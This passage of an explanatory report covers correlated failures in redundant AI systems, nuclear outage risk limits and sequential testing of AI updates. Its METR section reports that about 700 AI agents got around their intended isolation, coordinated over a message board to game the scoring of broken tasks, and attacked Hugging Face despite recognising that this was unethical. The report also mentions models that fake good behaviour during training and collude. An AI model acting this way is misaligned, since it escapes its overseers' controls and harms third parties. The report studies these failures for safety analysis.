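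The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of teams get any given hard input wrong, and no team gets the other inputs wrong. One version then fails on 1 input in 1,000, but two fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if they failed independently. With a third version, all three fail together on 1 in 100,000.

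Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. This is the best theoretical argument for deliberate diversity. But both teams work from the same specification, and a passage that is ambiguous for one method is probably ambiguous for the other.

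Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that channels fail independently at very high reliability. Testing two channels separately takes far fewer trials than testing them as a pair, but multiplying the resulting failure probabilities assumes the independence that only the longer test could show.

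In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-input screen. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs in different languages and from different agents shared failures, many of which came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

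Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Ron and colleagues reasonably conclude that the technique is useful. However, if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed on less than one input in the million. A budget that multiplied the individual failure rates would have understated the risk by a factor of more than 100.

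### Do different language models make different mistakes?

An operator who wants a second opinion on an AI system's output will probably consider asking another AI system. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, estimated how much this helps, using programs that twelve models wrote to solve 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the gain expected under independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

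*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

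On the Hugging Face data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and capability mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often when both were wrong. So although more capable models make fewer mistakes, two of them are more likely to make the same mistake when both are wrong.

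Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. An AI system that reviews the grid's schedules could approve bad ones for the same reason.

Even models that err independently would share more wrong answers than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to a particular wrong answer. The pairs still shared more errors than this stricter baseline predicts.

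They also tested whether models that write differently fail differently. They measured difference by how little one model's text helps a compression program shorten the other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The association is fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning, but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

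Voting can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Confidence may not help identify these errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the comparison covers only 46 questions.

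None of these percentages can serve as β, which depends on how often the second model fails given that the first has. Agreement when both models are wrong is measured only over cases where both have failed. The benchmark errors are also frequent and ordinary, and nobody has measured whether the rare errors that would cause a catastrophe are more or less correlated than these. The results do rule out zero as a default for β.

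### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine techniques for making an AI system behave as intended, hoping that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

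Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques by asking which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in RLHF, from another AI system in RLAIF and from a weaker supervisor in weak-to-strong training. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity, and iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.

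| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay for safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
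| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |

Every condition that could defeat RLHF could also defeat RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, so a developer who uses all three has much less than three layers of protection. Debate and representation engineering share only the failure condition in the last row, which makes them a promising pair if developers can combine them. Dung and Mai note, however, that nobody has yet shown debate working in a highly capable general system.

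The table shows which techniques could fail together under a shared condition, but it gives no probabilities for the condition or for each technique failing under it. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable. For example, Dung and Mai's table does not mark iterated amplification as vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their discussion says that systems trained this way may be prone to both. They describe the analysis as exploratory and the list of conditions as incomplete. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which a real deployment would probably use. The table is useful for finding pairs of techniques that should get no credit for independence, but it can't justify multiplying the failure probabilities of other pairs.

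### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

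Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to cheat. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research on cheating would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

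METR had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the reading, and its data miss a small part of the activity. It did not study whether the episode was part of a wider pattern. The 1,200 agents were only those, out of tens of thousands, that had found the message board, so 700 out of 1,200 is not the probability that an agent misbehaves.

Even so, the agents clearly did not fail independently. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of joining an attack, we would expect one or two to join. These agents had similar training, many faced the same kind of broken task, and they could talk to each other. The beta-factor model does not cover this communication, because it assumes that a shared cause acts on every part directly. Here one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, so testing agents in isolation could have missed the problem.

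A copy of an AI system should get no credit in the budget as a check on another copy unless there is evidence that it catches the other copy's failures.

The second concerns the number of copies. The thousand independent grid systems in the earlier example have about a 4% chance of at least one blackout in five years, and a blackout would almost certainly affect only one region. If the same systems always fail together, the chance of any blackout falls to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, but all thousand regions then lose power at once. The expected number of regional blackouts is the same in both cases. Perfect correlation would therefore count as an improvement under a budget that limits only the chance of at least one blackout. The body that sets the budget needs a separate, much smaller limit for simultaneous failures.

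### How much credit should redundancy get?

In aviation, redundancy gets no credit without a common mode analysis, and process engineers cap the credit they give to the ordinary control system. The operator of an AI system could similarly set a minimum β, perhaps 10%, for any two layers that both depend on a language model. If each layer had a failure probability of 10⁻³, the operator could then claim a joint failure probability no lower than about 10⁻⁴. The 10% would be a judgement, but so is the assumption that β is zero, which is implicit in multiplying the two probabilities.

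Forced diversity can reduce the real correlation between failures, but buying from a second supplier may not be enough because, according to the NRC, a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Equipment with different designs can also share a weak part. In 1998, shaft seals failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The NRC's risk models do not put a plant's emergency generators and its separate blackout generators in the same common-cause groups, which the NRC admits is optimistic because the two may share maintenance and surroundings. For the grid, a controller built on fixed physical limits is a better backup for an AI optimiser than a second AI model because it does not learn from data, though it could still share the optimiser's sensors.

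Measuring the correlation would be better than either, where it is practical. The grid's operator could run simulated emergencies, collect the schedules that the control room missed, and test the backup controller on those. If the control room misses 1 in 10, collecting 500 missed schedules would take about 5,000 drills. If the backup stopped all 500, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 6 in 1,000 of the cases where it is the only protection left.

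If nobody can measure the dependence between layers, the operator can assume the worst case and give no credit for the weaker layer. For causes that can each produce a catastrophe alone, assuming the worst case means adding their probabilities, which makes the budget only slightly stricter. The common objection that worst-case budgets are too conservative to use is more serious for layers. The table shows how reliable the backup controller would have to be to keep the optimiser within 6 × 10⁻⁵ blackouts a year.

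| When the backup fails, the control room also misses | The backup may fail on | Tests without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of schedules (independent) | 6 × 10⁻³ of demands | 500 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 2,500 |
| 100% (worst case) | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 |

In the worst case, the backup must be ten times less likely to fail, which means SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. Conventional equipment can achieve this, but it is expensive. Testing a controller automatically 5,000 times probably costs much less than running 5,000 drills with people. The conservative assumption is affordable here, and it removes the need for a claim about human behaviour that would be difficult to defend.

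It would be impractical for an airliner. If the safety analysis gave no credit for the monitor in the automatic trim system, the control channel alone would need to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour, which nobody could verify by testing. Aviation has to rely on arguments that parts fail independently, supported by physical separation and decades of service experience with similar parts. AI systems have much less service experience, and an optimiser that searches for schedules the checks will accept would further weaken the argument for independence.

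Giving the control room no credit in the calculation also gives managers a reason to close it to save money, even though it may well stop most of the bad schedules. The operator can avoid this by making the control room a fixed requirement, as the FAA does with its single-failure rule, and leaving it out of the arithmetic.

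## How do nuclear plants budget for temporary increases in risk?

Nuclear plants have spare pumps, valves and generators so that one breakdown does not lead to an accident. Each of these sometimes has to come out of service for testing or repair, and US plants do some of this work while the reactor is running. The plant then has less protection for hours or days, so its operators track the extra risk separately.

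Nuclear plants measure risk mainly by core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year in which a significant part of the nuclear fuel melts. They calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines fault trees for the whole plant. Because the containment building may hold the radioactive material even after the fuel melts, the NRC also sets guidelines for large early releases, in which material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. These guidelines are ten times stricter but work the same way, so the figures below are for core damage.

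Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in ten years and has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, the operators restore power too late to prevent core damage in 1 case out of 10. If the generators fail independently, the core damage frequency from this cause is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per year. While one generator is out for repair, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per year, a hundred times higher.

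How much this matters depends on how long the repair takes. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, defines the accumulated extra probability as

(current frequency − baseline frequency) × time.

If taking equipment out for repair raises the core damage frequency by 10⁻⁴ per year, a repair lasting 3.65 days (0.01 years) adds about 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. When different equipment is out at different times, these increases add up.

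A yearly average does not show these peaks in risk. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British reactor gives a calculated core damage frequency of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year with preventive maintenance and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ without it, so maintenance adds about 9%. If all of that extra risk fell in a single week, the frequency during that week would be almost six times the level without maintenance, but the yearly average would be the same.

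### Limits for permanent and temporary changes

US plants work with three sets of limits. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers permanent changes to a plant's licence. Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers changes to completion times, which limit how long important equipment may be out of service, such as 72 hours or 7 days. If a repair takes longer, the plant normally has to shut down. For everyday maintenance, the NRC's maintenance rule requires plants to assess the risk before they take equipment out of service, and industry guidance, NUMARC 93-01, explains how to do this.

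| Decision | Increase in core damage risk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent change (1.174) | Below 10⁻⁶ per year | The NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per year | The NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ per year |
| | Above 10⁻⁵ per year | The NRC will not normally consider it |
| Longer completion time (1.177) | Below 10⁻⁶ per outage | Counts as small |
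| One-time extension (1.177) | Below 10⁻⁵ per outage | Acceptable with effective precautions |
| Maintenance (NUMARC 93-01) | Below 10⁻⁶ per outage | Normal work controls |
| | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per outage | Plants must take precautions |

The limits for permanent changes are frequencies, while the outage limits are probabilities for a single outage, so comparing them requires knowing how often outages happen. The outage figures come from a revision of Regulatory Guide 1.177 that predates the NRC's January 2021 update, which is recorded in its notice *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021). Weglian still gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as the thresholds in use in 2026. In 2012, the NRC withdrew the guide that had endorsed this part of NUMARC 93-01 and moved its contents into Regulatory Guide 1.160.

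The NRC says the boundaries for permanent changes are intentionally blurry, because risk models are too approximate to settle close cases. It also restricts how a company may offset one risk against another. A plant that proposes several changes together should not use better earthquake protection to justify a higher risk from a more likely event, such as a burst steam generator tube. A budget that limited only total risk would allow this trade as long as the total did not rise.

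A shorter completion time is not always safer, because shutting down a reactor has its own risks. Some equipment that might be out of service, such as the system that removes leftover heat, is needed during a shutdown. The NRC therefore allows a company to compare the risk of finishing the repair at full power with the risk of shutting down.

### Calculated completion times

A fixed completion time treats each piece of equipment separately. A 72-hour limit for a diesel generator, for example, stays the same even if a cooling pump is also broken. NEI 06-09, a guidance document from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, proposed an alternative in which a plant calculates the completion time from its current condition. The NRC accepted the method in May 2007, with limitations and conditions.

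The calculation uses a program called a risk monitor, which contains a version of the plant's risk model. When staff report that a component is out of service, the program treats it as failed and recalculates the core damage frequency. It can then work out when the accumulated extra probability of core damage will reach two thresholds. The plant must take precautions at 10⁻⁶ and return the component to service before the total reaches 10⁻⁵, or within 30 days if that is sooner. The plant doesn't need the NRC's permission each time it uses a calculated completion time.

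| Extra core damage frequency | Precautions start after | 10⁻⁵ reached after | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per year | 36.5 days | 1 year | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁴ per year | 3.65 days | 36.5 days | 30 days |
| 10⁻³ per year | 8.8 hours | 3.65 days | 3.65 days |

The middle row shows the diesel generator repair. It reaches the 30-day limit before the risk limit, and the extra probability at 30 days is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁶. The two limits coincide at an extra frequency of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, so the calculated risk sets the deadline only above that frequency.

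The deadline comes sooner if something else breaks. Suppose that ten days into the repair, when the extra probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, a pump fails and the extra frequency rises to 10⁻³ per year. The plant would use up the remaining 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ in 2.7 days, whereas before the failure it had 20 days left. If mechanics fix the pump in one day, the extra probability will have reached 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the generator repair can continue until about day 27, when the total reaches 10⁻⁵.

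Precautions include briefing operators on the actions that matter most, working on the repair around the clock, and postponing other work that would raise the risk. Weglian notes that these precautions should lower the actual risk even if the model does not include them. In that case, the calculated risk is slightly too high.

### Many small increases

Plants usually summarise their current risk with colours. Green means normal work, yellow and orange call for increasing precautions, and plants never enter red voluntarily. Many plants have based the colours on the momentary frequency, for example with yellow at 2 times the baseline, orange at 10 times and red at 20 times.

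Weglian points out that rating risk as a multiple of the baseline penalises safer plants. Suppose a repair adds 10⁻⁴ per year at a plant with a baseline frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year. The total is 11 times the baseline, which is rated orange. If the company then improves the plant to halve the baseline, the same repair raises the total to 21 times the baseline, which is rated red, although the repair adds the same amount of risk as before.

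Most US companies are therefore moving to colours based on the accumulated extra probability, typically with yellow above 10⁻⁶, orange above 5 × 10⁻⁶ and red above 10⁻⁵. They also need a rule for when to reset the total to zero. Some plants could reset it every week, and others when the frequency falls back close to the baseline.

Resetting the count can hide a large total. A plant that accumulated 9 × 10⁻⁷ every week and reset the count each time would be green all year, yet it would add 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to its yearly risk, almost five times the largest permanent increase the NRC would normally consider.

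The NRC notes that the rules on completion times do not usually restrict how often a plant can use them. A company that wants a permanently longer completion time therefore has to meet the yearly limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 as well as the limit per outage. If each outage adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk and the plant expects 12 a year, the yearly increase is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is over the yearly limit even though every outage is within its own. The NRC also expects companies to track the combined effect of successive changes.

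The yearly figure is a forecast, because a company asking for a longer completion time has no data on how it will use the extra time. The NRC tells companies to assume that equipment will break down as often as before. Someone has to check later how many outages the plant actually had.

### Has it worked?

According to Weglian, the maintenance rule and maintenance at full power profoundly changed the US industry. Companies concentrated on the systems that performed worst, equipment became more reliable, and plants had fewer unplanned outages and produced more electricity. This is the industry's own account, and it does not separate the effect of the rule from that of other changes at the time. It also covers the maintenance rule, not calculated completion times. Good evidence on those would include how much of the 10⁻⁵ budget plants typically use and whether they use more of it over time.

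### Objections

These budgets depend on the accuracy of the risk model. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, argued in a report that plant risk assessments assume plants always comply with safety requirements, even though plants were reporting more than a thousand violations a year. It also said the assessments assume that plants have no design problems and ageing does no damage. It concluded that the industry and the regulator were using flawed results in ways that increased the danger to the public.

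For completion times, the NRC's main reply is that the model's errors tend to cancel, because the calculation subtracts the baseline risk from the risk during the outage and both come from the same model. If the model leaves out a cause that adds 10⁻⁵ per year whether or not the generator is working, the omission does not change the difference.

This is a good reply for causes unrelated to the missing equipment, but not for flaws in the equipment that remains. Suppose the second diesel generator has a design fault and would fail 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 100, so that the true frequency during the repair is 10⁻³ per year. The plant should finish within 3.65 days, but its software allows 30 days, by which time the extra probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, eight times the limit. The design faults in the Union of Concerned Scientists' list are therefore most dangerous when the plant relies on the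 calculation.

The NRC suggests precautions such as testing the second generator before starting work on the first. It also tells analysts to consider why a component is out of service. If mechanics removed it for routine maintenance, its twin is probably fine, but if it broke, the same cause may have damaged both.

The NRC accepts that every risk model leaves out some causes of accidents. It says that the size of an unanalysed risk is difficult, if not impossible, to determine, and that nobody can yet calculate how the quality of a company's management affects risk. The 10⁻⁵ limit therefore cannot be the only safeguard, and the NRC also relies on defence in depth, which means keeping several layers of protection whatever the calculated risk. A company can't justify a longer completion time by a low calculated risk alone, and it should not rely too heavily on procedures to make up for missing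 equipment.

The limits may also encourage plants to use all the risk they allow. A manager with a 30-day completion time has less reason to hurry than one with a three-day limit. A plant can also use the allowance again for the next repair. If a plant with a baseline risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year used the full 10⁻⁵ twice in a year, it would double its risk for that year.

The NRC has partly addressed this by being stricter when companies approve their own changes. The guidelines have blurry boundaries when NRC staff review a request, but a company using a self-approval process may not accept a result above them. Calculated completion times are also limited to 30 days. The late start of precautions is harder to defend, since briefing the operators takes very little effort. According to questions on the draft guidance, a plant with a 30-day completion time would not have to take precautions for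 the first three days.

### A separate account for short periods

The nuclear method combines three controls, none of which is adequate alone. A limit on accumulated probability would by itself allow an extra frequency of 10⁻² per year for almost nine hours, and a small error in the model could mean that the true risk is much higher than calculated. The red band on the momentary frequency rules this out. But a ceiling on the frequency alone would allow a moderate increase to continue indefinitely, so plants must also limit how long it lasts. Compulsory precautions reduce the risk during that time. Airlines use a simpler time limit, under which an airliner may fly with certain equipment broken only if mechanics repair it within a fixed period.

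The NRC's limits apply to increases in risk above a plant's baseline, and its figure of 10⁻⁴ per year for the whole plant is a guideline. Under a fixed catastrophe budget, the operator would have to set aside a share for outages in advance. For example, a share of 10⁻⁴ over five years would cover ten outages that each used 10⁻⁵, whether the missing equipment was a diesel generator or the monitor on an AI system. After the tenth, the operator would have to shut the system down for repairs or take the extra risk from another share.

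## Can the spending schedules of clinical trials pace AI risk over time?

Statisticians who run clinical trials also divide a fixed total over time, in their case the chance of a false positive, which in a drug trial means concluding that a useless drug works. A trial can last for years, so a monitoring committee checks the results along the way and may stop early if the drug is clearly helping. Each check adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. If the committee applies a test with a 5% false-positive rate each time, the overall rate is about 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

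Developers have the same problem when they repeatedly check an update to an AI system as test results come in. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, simulated an AI component that proposes new monitoring rules, such as how soon hospital staff must respond to an alarm. A new rule may replace the old one only if it holds in at least 90% of cases. When the rule actually held in 89.9% of cases, a standard test, repeated as cases accumulated, wrongly approved it in 190 of 1,000 runs. When the rule held in 89%, the test wrongly approved it in 56. A test that spread its allowance for error over all the checks made no wrong approvals in either set of runs.

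This protection requires more data. For a rule that truly held in 98% of cases, the median number of cases before approval rose from 54 to 240, and to 1,461 with a more cautious method that does not assume the cases are independent.

### Alpha spending

The statisticians Lan and DeMets published the standard solution in 1983. Before the trial, the designers choose a function α*(t), where t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far. The function rises from 0 at the start to α, the total chance of a false positive, at the end. For consecutive looks at the data at t₁ and t₂, the trial may spend α*(t₂) − α*(t₁) at the later look. The designers set the threshold for that look so that the chance of a false positive there, with none at earlier looks, equals this amount. They don't have to fix the number or dates of the looks in advance, as long as the timing doesn't depend on the results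 so far.

Two functions are especially common:

- O'Brien–Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)
- Pocock type: α*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is set so that the function reaches α at the end. For α = 0.05, z is 1.96.

| Fraction of the data collected | Spent, O'Brien–Fleming type | Spent, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
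| 50% | 0.0056 | 0.031 |
| 75% | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Halfway through, the O'Brien–Fleming type has spent 11% of the total and the Pocock type 62%. With one look at halfway and one at the end, the O'Brien–Fleming type stops early only for an overwhelming result, and the final p-value must be below about 0.048, close to the 0.05 required without an early look. The Pocock type makes it easier to stop early but requires a final p-value below about 0.028. In both cases the two thresholds add up to slightly more than 0.05. This is allowed because the looks share data, so false positives at the two looks often occur together. The union bound ignores this overlap and would require slightly stricter thresholds.

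### Sequences with no planned end

If the grid's developer updates the optimiser every month and nobody knows which update will be the last, the operator needs an endless list of shares with a finite sum. The operator can give test k the fraction 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the total, counting from k = 0, so the fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each fraction equals 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), so everything in the sum cancels except the initial 1. Halving the share each time also works.

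*SGM* (2025) proposes this kind of accounting for AI systems that modify themselves. It treats a test's power, the chance of approving a good update, as a separate requirement. A valid error schedule can still require more evidence than anyone can gather. The table shows how many trials without a failure are needed to show that an update fails less than once in 1,000 trials, if the total error is 0.05 and each test uses fresh data.

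| Schedule | 1st update | 10th update | 100th update | All 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 100 planned tests | 7,600 | 7,600 | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) | 3,700 | 7,700 | 12,200 | 1.0 million |
| Halving | 3,700 | 9,900 | 72,300 | 3.8 million |

The number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of 1/share. Under the middle schedule, the hundredth share is about 5,000 times smaller than the first, but the test needs only 3.3 times as much data. Halving the share at each update eventually requires much more data because the shares shrink exponentially. An operator who can run only 7,700 trials per update could not approve an eleventh update under the middle schedule, however safe it was.

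*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) finds the same pattern for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. In its example, the number of observations needed for each measured quantity rises from 84,564 for the first update to 231,929 for the hundredth. In a simulation, Lonkar's test approved between 53% and 76% of the beneficial updates with 5,000 observations in each of two samples, and all of them with 20,000. The simulation used large, clear-cut effects and no real agent, so it probably overstates how well the method would perform. The count of tests can't restart after a rejection, a rollback or a change of strategy, because the shares would then no longer add up to the total. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves a similar lifetime guarantee that assumes nothing about who proposes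 the updates.

### Stopping at any time and reusing error

Tests based on betting don't need a planned amount of data, unlike Lan and DeMets's method, in which t is a fraction of that amount. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each trial that the update is safer than the limit. If it is not, the bets are fair or worse, and the tester has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore stop and approve the update on reaching 20 units, with an error rate of at most 5%, without having planned when to look. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

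Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials. If the tester stakes everything each time, every success multiplies the money by 1/0.999, and it reaches 20 units after about 3,000 successes, which is the rule of three again. But a single failure leaves the tester with nothing. A tester who stakes half the money each time needs about 6,000 successes if there are no failures, and about 1,400 more to make up for each failure.

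Online multiple testing is the branch of statistics for tests that arrive one after another, possibly without end. Some of its methods let testers reuse part of the total. In the simplest method, when an update passes its test, the tester adds that test's share to the next test's share. With a total of 0.05 and the schedule above, the first test has 0.025. If the first update passes, the second test has 0.033 instead of 0.008. If it fails, the 0.025 can't be reused.

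Reusing an approved update's share still keeps the total chance of a wrong approval within its limit. If the update was safe, its test could not have produced a wrong approval, so none of its share was used. If it was unsafe, a wrong approval has already happened, and because the guarantee limits only the chance of at least one, later wrong approvals don't count further against it. A refused update may have been unsafe, in which case its test had a real chance of approving it, so its share is spent even though no wrong approval occurred.

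### Dejavu

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) combines these tools in a method called Dejavu, which tests a new policy before the policy acts in the real world. A policy is the learned rule by which a robot or other controller chooses its actions. Developers often train policies in simulation, and a policy that is safe there may not be safe in the real world.

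1. The developers train a candidate in simulation and freeze it.
2. They use importance sampling to estimate the candidate's cost in real use from records of the current policy. A cost gets a weight of 2 if the candidate would have been twice as likely to take the actions that led to it.
3. They calculate an upper limit on this cost with a betting test and check it as more records arrive. If the limit falls to the allowed cost or below, the candidate replaces the current policy.
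4. After an approval, they start a new set of records and carry the passing share forward. After a refusal, they keep the records and test the next candidate on them.

The developers fix all the shares for a set of records before collecting it, and hold some back for later candidates. In the experiments, the total allowed for wrong approvals was 0.075. By the paper's formula, the first test's share was 0.019. If every candidate passed, the next two shares would be 0.027 and 0.032, and later shares would slowly approach 0.048 instead of shrinking to zero. If the first candidate failed, the second share would be 0.009 and the third 0.003.

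The guarantee assumes that the cost of each step has a known maximum, the weights stay below a known cap, nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the current policy's records, and the initial policy is safe. Tangri and Calliess allow a further 2.5% for the chance that the initial policy is unsafe, which brings the total to 10%. They also assume that the real environment doesn't change and that the records are independent of one another, but note that many systems in continuous operation violate both conditions.

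Dejavu was tested on three simulated tasks in which the "real" environment was less forgiving than the training simulation: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal, and a small grid with icy tiles. Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its allowance for unsafe policies and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. An older method with a separate error allowance for each test was safe but barely improved the policy. Training directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often led to unsafe policies. Twenty runs are too few to check a 10% limit closely, since even 20 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

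One assumption of the proof did not fully hold on the running robot, where trimming weights above the cap removed 20% of the total weight on average. Trimming makes the method underestimate a candidate's loss. If the loss were the same at every step, trimming could hide a total loss of up to 20, when the limit was 5. The deployed policies' measured losses suggest that the real error was much smaller, but the proof does not cover these runs.

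Tangri and Calliess call the need for data the method's main limitation. On the running robot, Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million real steps (about 9,600 episodes) of the 10 million allowed. It needs more data as the candidate's true cost approaches the limit, which is more likely with a poor simulator because it produces worse candidates. Rare catastrophes make the requirement far larger. Suppose the grid's operator used Dejavu to show that a new optimiser had at most a 2 × 10⁻⁴ chance of causing a blackout in five years. Reweighting old records would avoid the danger of trying out the new optimiser, but with the same cap on the weights, the paper's formula requires at least 108,000 five-year records on average.

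### Slow decline across updates

Lifetime error control doesn't prevent what statisticians call bio-creep. Regulators sometimes approve a product if it is not much worse than the one it replaces. If each update to a diagnostic program is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lose ten points even if no test made a mistake. Jean Feng and colleagues have studied this risk in machine-learning medical software. According to Tangri and Calliess, a 2022 method by Feng and colleagues for approving model updates also passes a successful test's share of the error budget on to later tests.

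Lonkar proposes comparing every update with one fixed reference version, which limits the total loss to one point. To replace the reference, developers must test the new one against the old, and each of these tests has its own tolerance and its own share of the error budget. The tolerances add up, so three replacements with a tolerance of half a point each, plus one point for the latest update, allow a total loss of 2.5 points. The tolerances are therefore a second budget, for lost quality, alongside the error budget for mistaken approvals.

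### What the tests measure

Neither budget protects anything that the tests do not measure. In Lanotte's alarm example, a proposed rule succeeded for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the most critical ones. The rule passed a test of the overall rate after 3,321 alarms, but it never passed a procedure that also tested the critical alarms separately. The separate test requires many cases when critical ones are rare. To show a success rate of at least 90% for critical cases, Lanotte's method needs 928 of them without a failure, which takes about 92,800 cases in total if only 1% are critical.

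His guarantee also covers only the cases recorded before approval, and extending it to later cases requires assuming that conditions stay the same. Lonkar's simulations show how badly such an assumption can fail. In them, an automatic grader overrated updates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Lonkar corrected for this bias by comparing the grader with a trusted reference on a separate sample. The corrected test approved no harmful updates in 3,000 simulated campaigns, while the uncorrected test approved at least one in 2,997 campaigns. But when the separate sample was unrepresentative and showed a bias of only 0.05, the corrected test approved a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns.

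### Scheduling harm instead of error

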